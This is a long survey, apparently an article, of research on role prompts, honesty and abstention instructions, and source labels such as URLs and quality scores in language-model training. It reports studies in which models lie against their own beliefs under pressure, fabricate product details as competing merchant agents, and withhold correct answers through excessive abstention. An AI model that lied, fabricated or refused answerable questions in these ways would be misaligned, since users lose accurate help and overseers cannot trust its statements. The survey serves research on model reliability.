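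Performing a role can also change more than style. When the researchers asked a model for a way to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries, it gave a generic outline. When they added "as a data scientist", its answer warned that the large amounts of fluid used in standard sepsis treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. Data scientists aren't known for this kind of medical knowledge. The model evidently had it already, and the role led it to give a fuller answer.

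### The role as extra length

Perhaps a role's content matters less than how much text it adds to the prompt or the answer. If so, any role should help about as much as the right one, neutral filler of the same length should also help, and the benefit should disappear when comparing answers of equal length.

The two small reasoning models that Hu and colleagues tested come closest to this, since almost any role raised their reasoning and coding scores, while an ordinary chat model became less accurate as roles got longer. Hu and colleagues compared roles with each other but not with neutral text of the same length, so even for the reasoning models they can't separate the effect of length from that of having a role. Sturgeon and colleagues included this control in a related test. Instead of naming a person, they put up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the prompt. Neutral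 facts of the same length did not have the same effect on the probe.

At least among the Qwen models, longer answers account for the increase in unsupported detail and for half or more of the gain in depth, but not all of it. Length also can't explain the small effect of replacing "good" with "bad", which leaves the prompt equally long. For chat models, the best reading of these results is that a role works mostly as an instruction to perform, which includes writing more. The idea that a role works as evidence about an author has the least support there.

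### How an expert manner misleads

Readers often judge an answer by its style because they can't check its content. This is reasonable with human writers, since technical vocabulary and specific figures take some effort to fake. A model given an expert role produces them easily, whether its answer is right or wrong.

In a made-up example, suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and without a role, 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones sound expert. Sounding expert then triples the odds that an answer is correct, so a reader can be 87.5% confident in an answer that sounds expert. Now suppose a role makes 90% of both correct and wrong answers sound expert, while accuracy stays at 70%. Sounding expert is no longer evidence that an answer is correct, but a reader who still trusts it as before will be 87.5% confident in 90% of the answers.

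A confident tone also seems to make readers check less. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by an AI about a pictured situation, with its reasoning. Some explanations were sound, and others had an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with an omission and 16% of the sound ones.

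Compared with a neutral tone, confident wording cut the odds that someone reported an error by about 39%, which would turn a 50% chance into 38%. People's agreement with the judgement and their stated trust in the system stayed about the same, so asking them about trust would not have revealed the effect. The estimate pools sound and flawed explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues tested certainty, not technical vocabulary, and they used moral judgements, which are harder to check than facts.

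Specialists may not be able to correct for an expert manner either. Abdullahi and colleagues had three language models rank anonymous answers to medical questions, and on safety the models generally preferred the answers given in a medical role. The researchers then chose cases in which all three models had agreed on the best answer and showed pairs of answers to three clinicians, two with more than ten years of practice. Even in these cases, the clinicians agreed only moderately about safety and reported low confidence in 95.9% of their responses about the quality of the reasoning.

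## Asking a chat model to be accurate or honest

Many prompts ask for reliability directly instead of asserting expertise, with lines such as "answer truthfully", "do not make things up" or "say so if you are unsure". "Answer truthfully" can be a request for accuracy (giving correct answers) or for honesty (saying what the model believes). It isn't obvious what a language model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical definition, treating a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else.

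Suppose a model answers "Sydney" whenever someone neutrally asks for the capital of Australia. If it tells a traveller that the capital is Sydney, it is being honest but is wrong. If a customer orders a brochure that names Canberra and the model writes it, the brochure is right, but the model is dishonest by this definition. An instruction to be honest could make the brochure worse, and it couldn't correct the mistake about Sydney.

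A prompt can raise a truthfulness score by getting the model to answer correctly more often, decline to answer more often, or contradict its own beliefs less often. Published scores often combine these effects, so a higher score may not reflect the improvement the user wanted.

### A professor with no comment

In an early test, *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Their "helpful" prompt mixed a persona with instructions, introducing a Professor Smith who had been told to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Their "harmful" prompt showed sample answers by a conspiracy theorist.

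They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" always counted as true. To allow for this, they also judged whether each answer was informative. The table is calculated from their totals.

| Prompt | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 5.5% | 71.1% |
| Default (sample trivia answers) | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |
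| Chat | 23.3% | 24.2% | 52.5% |
| Blog post | 24.0% | 11.7% | 64.3% |
| Helpful (Professor Smith) | 21.4% | 36.7% | 41.9% |
| Harmful | 10.9% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| A person with internet access | 87% | 7% | 6% |

The Professor Smith prompt nearly halved the share of false answers compared with the default prompt, a fall of 37.7 percentage points. But the share of true but uninformative answers rose by 34.5 points, and the share of true and informative answers rose by only 3.2 points, or about 26 questions. GPT-3 gave slightly more true and informative answers with no prompt at all. With the professor prompt, it replied that it had no comment when asked for great investments with no risk. It still gave a false answer when asked why it is dangerous to be an organ donor, saying that you might die in the process.

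The default prompt is also an unfairly weak baseline. Lin and colleagues had used it to select 437 of the questions, discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently got right. On the other 380 questions, the default prompt's truth score (a finer measure from 0 to 1) was 0.28 instead of 0.21, while the professor prompt's barely changed, at about 0.6.

The harmful prompt did cut the number of informative true answers, by 40%. As with the careless-student role in later chat models, making the model worse was easier than making it better. But GPT-3 was a base model, so the professor's instructions were part of a document for it to continue rather than an order to follow.

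A prompt that developers train into a model may do more. Lin and colleagues report other researchers' tests of a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the largest versions of this model did better as size increased, whereas larger models without that training did worse. The improvement with size was very slow, and it came from changing the model's weights, which a user typing "be honest" doesn't do.

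### Fewer errors and no new knowledge

A made-up example shows how abstention alone can reduce errors. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. When the user adds "say so if you are unsure", the model declines 40 of them. In one case it picks the 40 at random. In the other it is better than chance at identifying questions it would get wrong, and declines 30 of those and 10 it would have got right.

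| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Answers without a false statement | Right among the questions it answered | Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% | −60 |
| Declines at random | 36 | 24 | 40 | 76% | 60% | −36 |
| Declines with some insight | 50 | 10 | 40 | 90% | 83% | +20 |

Errors fall whether the model refuses at random or with some insight, but it gives no correct answers that it didn't have before. If it refuses at random, the answers it still gives are no more reliable. Refusing with some insight helps someone who would act on a wrong answer, but it also loses ten right answers.

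The last column gives one point for a right answer, none for declining and minus three for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is higher than the score of a model that refuses at random. A cautious instruction can therefore improve the score without making the model useful.

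One model can hallucinate less than another without being correct more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts each response into correct, hallucinated (made up) or abstained. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were both correct on 38.8% of questions, but Llama made up 30.0% of its responses and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma about 3%. This comparison is between models, not prompts, but the hallucination rates alone would make Llama seem to know far more. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and the researchers warn that too much abstention can severely limit a model's usefulness.

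### Instructions to admit uncertainty

Some experiments find that asking for abstention helps. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) added strict clauses about abstaining to its prompts and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models got better at abstaining and at answering questions overall, while smaller models improved less. The step-by-step reasoning may account for much of the gain in correct answers.

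In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), researchers told models to abstain when they lacked evidence, then asked 100 TruthfulQA questions without supplying any. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. Declining was always the right response, so a program that always printed "abstain" would also have scored 100%. In a separate 50-item test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrongly declined 10% of the answerable items.

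Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of letting a model abstain from the effect of asking for a particular degree of certainty. The study used 1,000 short factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), taken from three stages of chat training. The prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below some threshold, such as 75%, and gave the matching scoring rule. On half of the questions, Moon also tested the prompt with an added line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

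That extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have made the models much more cautious, lowered the rate by 0.8 points. Without the extra line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points. On 40% of the questions, one model version made decisions that were inconsistent with applying the rule with a fixed confidence in its answer, such as declining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one.

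When Moon forced the same models to answer, they were right on 35% to 61% of the questions. A model that declines 91% of questions can't be right on more than 9%, so the extra line made them withhold many correct answers. Users may think "I abstain" means the model doesn't know, when the model mostly says it because the prompt mentioned the phrase.

The models almost ignored the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. This suggests the problem wasn't only that they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. A separate program applied the threshold to the model's own estimate, calibrated on questions with known answers, and did better than the extra line at the 50% threshold. But when Moon calibrated the estimate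 on one set of questions and used it on another, the program did worse than the line at 75%.

Larger models respond to thresholds somewhat more. Moon summarises a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% all four would have scored higher by declining every question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o leaned more towards abstaining when the threshold was higher and when it had been less confident in its first choice. The threshold's effect was small: by the paper's estimate, raising it from 50% to 90% would add about 13 percentage points to the probability GPT-4o gave to abstaining, whereas a model that followed the rule would switch from answering to abstaining on every question where its confidence was between 50% and 90%.

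*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) added a sentence to the prompt telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, so as to avoid a penalty. The models kept answering, and their average confidence and how well their decisions matched it barely changed.

Some questions have no good answer however much a model knows, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false assumptions or outdated facts. A carefully written system prompt made the models abstain more often, but they conclude that it didn't fix the models' inability to reason about uncertainty. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less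 on average than the models they came from, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

Besides withholding answers they know, models sometimes answer questions that can't be solved. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish internally between problems that can and can't be solved but often fail to say when one can't be. An instruction to admit uncertainty ought to help most here, since the model already has the relevant information, but results from medicine suggest that such instructions can't be relied on. *CLEAR* (2026) added "I don't know" to the options in three sets of medical questions and reports inconsistent and often illogical shifts in rates of hallucination and abstention.

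### Statements against the model's own belief

Telling a model to "be honest" can increase the number of correct statements when the model has the right answer but would otherwise give a different one. Ren and colleagues set up this situation in 1,500 examples, each pairing a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. They also asked about each fact neutrally, at least three times, to establish the model's belief, and defined a lie as a statement that contradicts that belief.

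Without any honesty instruction, ten well-known models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Ren and colleagues put a line asking for "honest and truthful" responses before each scenario's own instructions. The honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B, but both models still lied often. The score is the share of examples without a lie, including evasive replies, so part of the gain could come from more evasion. Both models were released in 2023, so the result may not carry over to newer ones.

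Censored models offer a more natural test. Developers in China train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, but the models occasionally give the correct account, so they do have the knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to elicit it from two Qwen3 models, using 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They first compared system prompts on ten other questions. The best prompt for the larger model told it to be completely honest and never withhold facts, while the best for the smaller model told it that it was a neutral encyclopedia and didn't mention honesty.

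The effect of the system prompt differed greatly between the two models. Other methods raised the share of truthful answers more reliably, including filling the prompt with earlier questions and answers, and further training on honest replies about unrelated subjects. Nearly every method produced more truthful answers than the question alone, but none eliminated false answers. In these tests, training had pushed the model away from honesty, and a sentence in the prompt does little to counteract that.

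Honesty instructions can also fail to overcome pressure from the rest of the prompt. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) had language models act as competing merchants and compared their descriptions of the goods with the true attributes. It tested six honesty instructions, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. When the agents were under pressure to win, they fabricated details in 43% to 93% of cases with these instructions and 82% to 99% without them, depending on the model and the wording.

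Only one wording made a substantial difference, a warning that lying would damage the merchant's reputation. It reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, are the newest commercial models in any of these tests of honesty prompts, so the effect on the leading models of late 2026 is unknown. Besides asking for honesty, the warning gave the agent a reason to expect that lying would reduce its sales.

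## Sources, labels and metadata as stronger evidence

A seller of onion patches can write whatever he likes about himself. He can also register a name such as onionfacts.com, much as fake news sites put "true" and "real" in their names, but he can't publish at a national health service's web address.

In the earlier example of 1,000 web pages, a claim of expertise raised a page's chance of being reliable from 20% to 33%. If 80 of 2,000 reliable pages about colds were at the health service's address, and only 4 of 8,000 unreliable ones were, a page at that address would have a 95% chance of being reliable. The address would have a likelihood ratio of 80, compared with 2 for the claim of expertise.

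Most language models never get this evidence, because developers usually remove the address before training. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues proposed keeping it, and researchers have since tried this in several ways.

### Web addresses in training

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put a line naming the source website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", before every document for the first 90% of training. They trained the model to predict only the text after this line. For the last 10% they left the line out, so that the model would also work on prompts without a URL.

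The last stage, in which documents appear without addresses, was necessary. The researchers tested models with 1.6 billion parameters on ten sets of questions, with five worked examples before each question. A normally trained model averaged 55.7%. A model trained with an address before every document to the end averaged 50.3% when the prompt had no address. Adding the last stage raised the average to 56.7%, and a normally trained model needed 50% more text to reach that score.

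The researchers then invented a web address for each set of questions, without trying alternatives. They used factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA's science questions and socialskillsassessment.com for questions about social situations.

| Prompt | Normally trained model | Model trained with addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No address | 55.7% | 56.7% |
| Invented address | 55.8% | 57.2% |

The half-point gain is at most five more right answers per thousand questions, and it was uneven. With factquizmaster.com, the score on OpenBookQA rose only from 51.2% to 51.6%. On an easy science test, sciencestudyquiz.com lowered the score from 75.7% to 74.2%. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, factcheckfun.com raised the score by 1.6 points with the special training and 1.9 without it, so at least that gain didn't depend on the training.

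Web addresses made a bigger difference when the prompt had no worked examples. In this test, the researchers used two real sites, a trivia site and an anonymous message board known for offensive posts.

| Address in the prompt | Easy science | Hard science | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
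| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the trivia site's address added 6.2 points. That is about two thirds of the gain from five worked examples without an address, which brought the same model to 63.8%. Gao and colleagues didn't report this test for the normally trained model, so it is unclear how much of the 6.2-point gain depended on the special training.

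They also trained each model only once, because of the cost. To test how much chance matters, they took the normally trained model at the 90% mark and finished its training three times with different text. The averages were between 55.5% and 55.7%, while the scores on CommonsenseQA ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three versions shared most of their training, so complete runs would probably differ more. This affects the comparison between prompts less because it uses a single model, but another model trained in the same way might respond less to the addresses.

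### Why a made-up address can work

The address factquizmaster.com is itself a quality claim. No such site exists, and a dubious publisher might choose the words "fact" and "master". The address still worked slightly better than "by a leading expert" would lead one to expect.

A made-up address probably works because the addresses in the training data were real. The line at the top of each document always held the address where a program had found the page, so the model could learn what kind of text goes with what kind of name. It had never seen factquizmaster.com, but it had presumably seen many names that contained "quiz" or "fact". If most sites with such names had been scams, the model would have learned to associate the names with scams.

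The address may mainly select a genre. Quiz sites list short questions followed by their answers, as the tests do. Five worked examples establish the same layout, which would explain why the address added so little once the examples were included.

Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string, the same one for all pages from a site, and the model still averaged 56.7%. This supports the view that the training benefit has little to do with what the names mean, since marking which documents came from the same site was enough. But a prompter couldn't invent a useful address for such a model, because a new random string would have no familiar parts.

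The normally trained model had seen web addresses only inside the text of pages, where anyone can type them. A Wikipedia address at the start still made its output less toxic, as measured by an automatic classifier on 4,096 samples, but the reduction was larger for the model trained with addresses.

### When labels help and when they harm

Two follow-ups from 2025 found that the benefit depends on how much the prompt contains. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web pages filtered for educational value. They put the full URL before 90% of the documents and an empty label before the other 10%, and mixed the two throughout training.

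The model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine tests, against 46.7% for a normally trained one, when prompts contained five worked examples and no address. Without examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%. Adding a fitting address to the prompt raised 47.8% to 48.3%, the same half-point gain that Gao and colleagues found. But when the team copied the earlier training recipe, with addresses first and none at the end, the model did no better than the normal one. They suggest that differences in the data, model or testing software may be responsible.

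In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause using artificial languages. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, gave 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sequences began with labels that revealed some or all of the five choices. The researchers then gave each model the beginnings of sentences, without labels, and counted how often it completed them grammatically.

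| Length of the beginning | Trained without labels | Trained with three of the five labels | Trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 tokens | 83% | 86% | 82% |

A model continuing a text has to identify what kind of text it is and then write more of that kind. Training with labels makes the writing easier to learn because the label already identifies the kind of text, but it also gives the model less practice at identifying the kind itself. Higuchi and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activations. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labels. With longer beginnings, most of the difference disappeared.

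This also reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Gao and colleagues found that an address helped most when the prompt had no worked examples, while Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that training with addresses helped only when the prompt had some. Gao and colleagues put the address in the prompt, whereas the model in the other study, without examples, had to infer the source from the question alone, which training with labels makes harder. Someone who gives such a model a short prompt should therefore include the label.

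Developers now use the method on much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put a readable line before each training example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. At first they trained the model to predict this line as well as the text. Later they trained it to predict only the text, because they hypothesized that it had already learned to use the line.

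### Labels from raters and classifiers

A web address shows where a page was, but a reader still has to know whether the site is reliable. Other labels are meant to describe the text more directly, but what they select depends on how they were assigned, and their names can mislead. Keskar and colleagues put control codes before their training texts, including "Opinion" and "Thought". According to *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, "Opinion" stands for a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and "Thought" stands for a forum about the ideas people have in the shower.

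The code for product reviews could also include a rating. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) used high and low ratings to get positive and negative text from the model. A five-star rating means the reviewer liked the product, so a prompter who used it to ask for high-quality reviews would get enthusiastic ones.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a reward model, a program that rates text, to give the training data scores meant to reflect what people want. The language model learned to predict text given its score. Asking for text with a good score then cut undesirable content by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts designed to provoke such content, and the model did about as well on other tasks as a normally trained one. This worked much better than training normally and correcting the model afterwards.

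The undesirable content consisted of offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code. Programs can detect all three without knowing whether a statement is true, so the result doesn't establish that the method would work for accuracy. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) compares five ways of using such scores and found this method the best overall. However, removing low-scoring text gave better results on a programming test, and a method that penalises bad text directly held up better against attempts to provoke toxic output. The same work mentions a later model that got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its data.

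In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a label to steer a model away from unsafe text. They inserted a tag for potentially unsafe content into harmful passages of the training text. When the trained model writes, a program chooses each next token to make the tag as unlikely as possible. This relies on the model's own estimate of how its output would have been labelled, so nobody has to type "this is safe". The full method reduced successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but it also included filtering, rewritten versions of harmful pages and examples of refusals, so the tag accounts for only part of the reduction.

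Scores for general quality are the nearest equivalent to "by a leading expert", and results with them are mixed. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used scores from 0 to 5 for educational value, assigned by a small classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings. Training with these scores didn't speed up learning. Adding "Quality Score: 5" to the prompt raised the average of the model trained with them from 46.6% to 47.0%, barely above the 46.7% of a model trained without labels.

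They also had GPT-4o rate the models' continuations of 50 prompts about health and 50 about history. On health, the rating was 8.20 out of 10 with and without the label. On history, the label raised it from 5.36 to 5.67. They then amplified the label's effect on the model's choice of words, and the ratings rose to 8.69 on health and 6.45 on history. But with the same amplification, the normally trained model, which had never seen a quality score in training, got 7.04 on history. Either the words "Quality Score: 5" already had some effect on it, or the ratings were too noisy to distinguish the two models.

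*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) partly revised the result on learning speed. The filter had removed every page scoring below 3, so only three scores remained. With finer scores, such as 37 instead of 4, the model reached 47.3% and learned about as fast as one trained with addresses. A label that puts most pages in the same few groups carries little information, as does a word of praise that appears in nearly every scientific abstract.

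Fan, Hashemi and colleagues also put the same five meaningless new tokens before each document, and the model reached 47.1%. These tokens contained no score, so the content of the fine scores may account for only a small part of their benefit. The model's attention to the tokens differed between good and bad documents, which suggests that it had learned on its own to record quality in them.

### Naming a source in the prompt

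Ordinary users can't retrain a model, but they can ask it to rely on a source. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added such requests after questions and measured whether the answers were right and how much the model quoted Wikipedia. They defined quoting as the share of all 25-character stretches in the model's text that also occur in Wikipedia. Wikipedia pages score 99.9% on this measure, and random documents from a mixed corpus score about 17%.

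The table gives results for ChatGPT on two of the four question sets. The quoting figures are for Natural Questions.

| Text added after the question | Quoting from Wikipedia | Correct on Natural Questions | Correct on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| A request to use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
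| A request to use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 33.0% | 30.2% | 73.2% |
| An announcement of a direct quote from Wikipedia | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |

The choice of source clearly affected the wording. Quoting was more than ten points higher with the strictest Wikipedia request than with the Reddit request, but accuracy differed by only about two points on one set and one point on the other. The prompt that named a source and also claimed expertise and confidence did worse than no prompt on both sets, by 2.7 and 4.6 points, while the plain request did slightly better than no prompt.

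On these questions, ChatGPT answered before explaining, and the researchers measured quoting in the explanation. Sentences recalled from Wikipedia therefore came too late to help the model find the answer. A prompt that made the model recall the source first might improve accuracy more.

Weller and colleagues also grouped explanations by how much they quoted and checked 50 from each group by hand. Made-up content fell from 20% in the group that quoted least to 6% in the group that quoted most. Part of this drop may be due to the subject matter. ChatGPT also quoted more when the people and things in the question often appeared together in the corpus, and models tend to be more accurate about those anyway.

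Quoting didn't guarantee a correct answer. One question was how to finish Smokey the Bear's slogan, "Remember only you can", which is about preventing forest fires. A small model told to use Wikipedia answered "Only you can remember", then added a passage about memory that matched Wikipedia better than its earlier attempt.

An 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions quoted about twice as much with the "according to Wikipedia" request as without it, while a similar model without that training quoted about the same amount either way. This is consistent with the request working mainly as an instruction, although a few openings that named Wikipedia also helped the base model that Zhou and colleagues tested.

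A quotation is easier to check than an attribution such as "According to Wikipedia" because it gives the reader exact words to search for. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes training models to quote from trusted text, so that a program can check whether a passage occurs there.

### Learning which markers to trust

Labels could also affect what a model learns in the first place. Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked true and false statements with two different random strings, and the model later learned more from text marked with the more reliable string. They found the same effect in models from other families, in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. It also appeared when the text after the string was a full sentence, such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

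They also tried the ordinary words "is" and "isn't", without first giving the model any evidence of which was reliable. When asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on the "is" statements than on the "isn't" statements. But it did no better on questions that required using the information, such as which country the person came from. The meaning of the words had some influence, but less than one might expect from such a plain statement of what is true.

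The model didn't seem to retain where its information came from. The researchers trained classifiers to tell, from the model's activations while it read a question, which of the two strings had introduced the person the question was about. In the main version of the experiment, the classifiers failed. The string had apparently affected how the model stored the statement but wasn't used again when the model answered. If this holds for real sources, asking a model to ignore what it learned from unreliable websites would be of little use, because it may not be able to identify those facts.

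Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data, and they don't know whether the effect occurs with the text that developers use. If it does, it could reduce accuracy, because the model treats a source as reliable when its statements fit the rest of the data, and a popular conspiracy theory fits the many other pages that repeat it. The researchers warn that someone could exploit this by publishing enough consistent material.

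### Wrong sources and wrong labels

A prompter who types a false label usually gets text that suits the label, whether or not it is true. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi prompted their model with "Paris is known for" and the address of a medical news site, and amplified the address's influence. The model praised the city's medical excellence and credited it with the discoveries of HIV, X-rays and insulin. French researchers did identify HIV in Paris, but Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in Würzburg and a team in Toronto discovered insulin. When they used a label for personal blogs about fashion and amplified it more strongly, the model wrote that assassins killed Julius Caesar because he wore too much jewellery.

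Labels can also be wrong in the training data. A site name covers everything on the site, so reddit.com labels both careful answers by scientists and horror stories presented as true. Full page addresses did better than site names alone in tests by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (47.7% against 47.2%), but hardly better in those by Gao and colleagues (56.8% against 56.7%). Sites also change hands, and an advertiser who buys a respected name acquires its record. Such errors matter more when the label is usually right, since the model in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment absorbed wrong statements that came with a mostly reliable tag.

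A more immediate problem for a prompter is that most available models were never trained with these labels. Gao and colleagues also didn't study whether the effect of web addresses lasts when developers train a base model further as a chat assistant. An address typed into a chat model may be just another unchecked line of text.

Authors can't forge a classifier's scores, but the scores depend on which features the classifier rewards. This one imitates Llama 3's ratings of how educational a page seemed, and it doesn't check facts. Suppose that it gives its top score to 30% of reliable pages and to 15% of unreliable ones, because some unreliable pages are written like textbooks. The top score then only doubles the odds that a page is reliable, just as the claim of expertise did. Authors who know what raises the score can also write for it, as they already do for search engines. Researchers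 would have to check the statements on pages with high and low scores to find out whether the score is better evidence than the byline.
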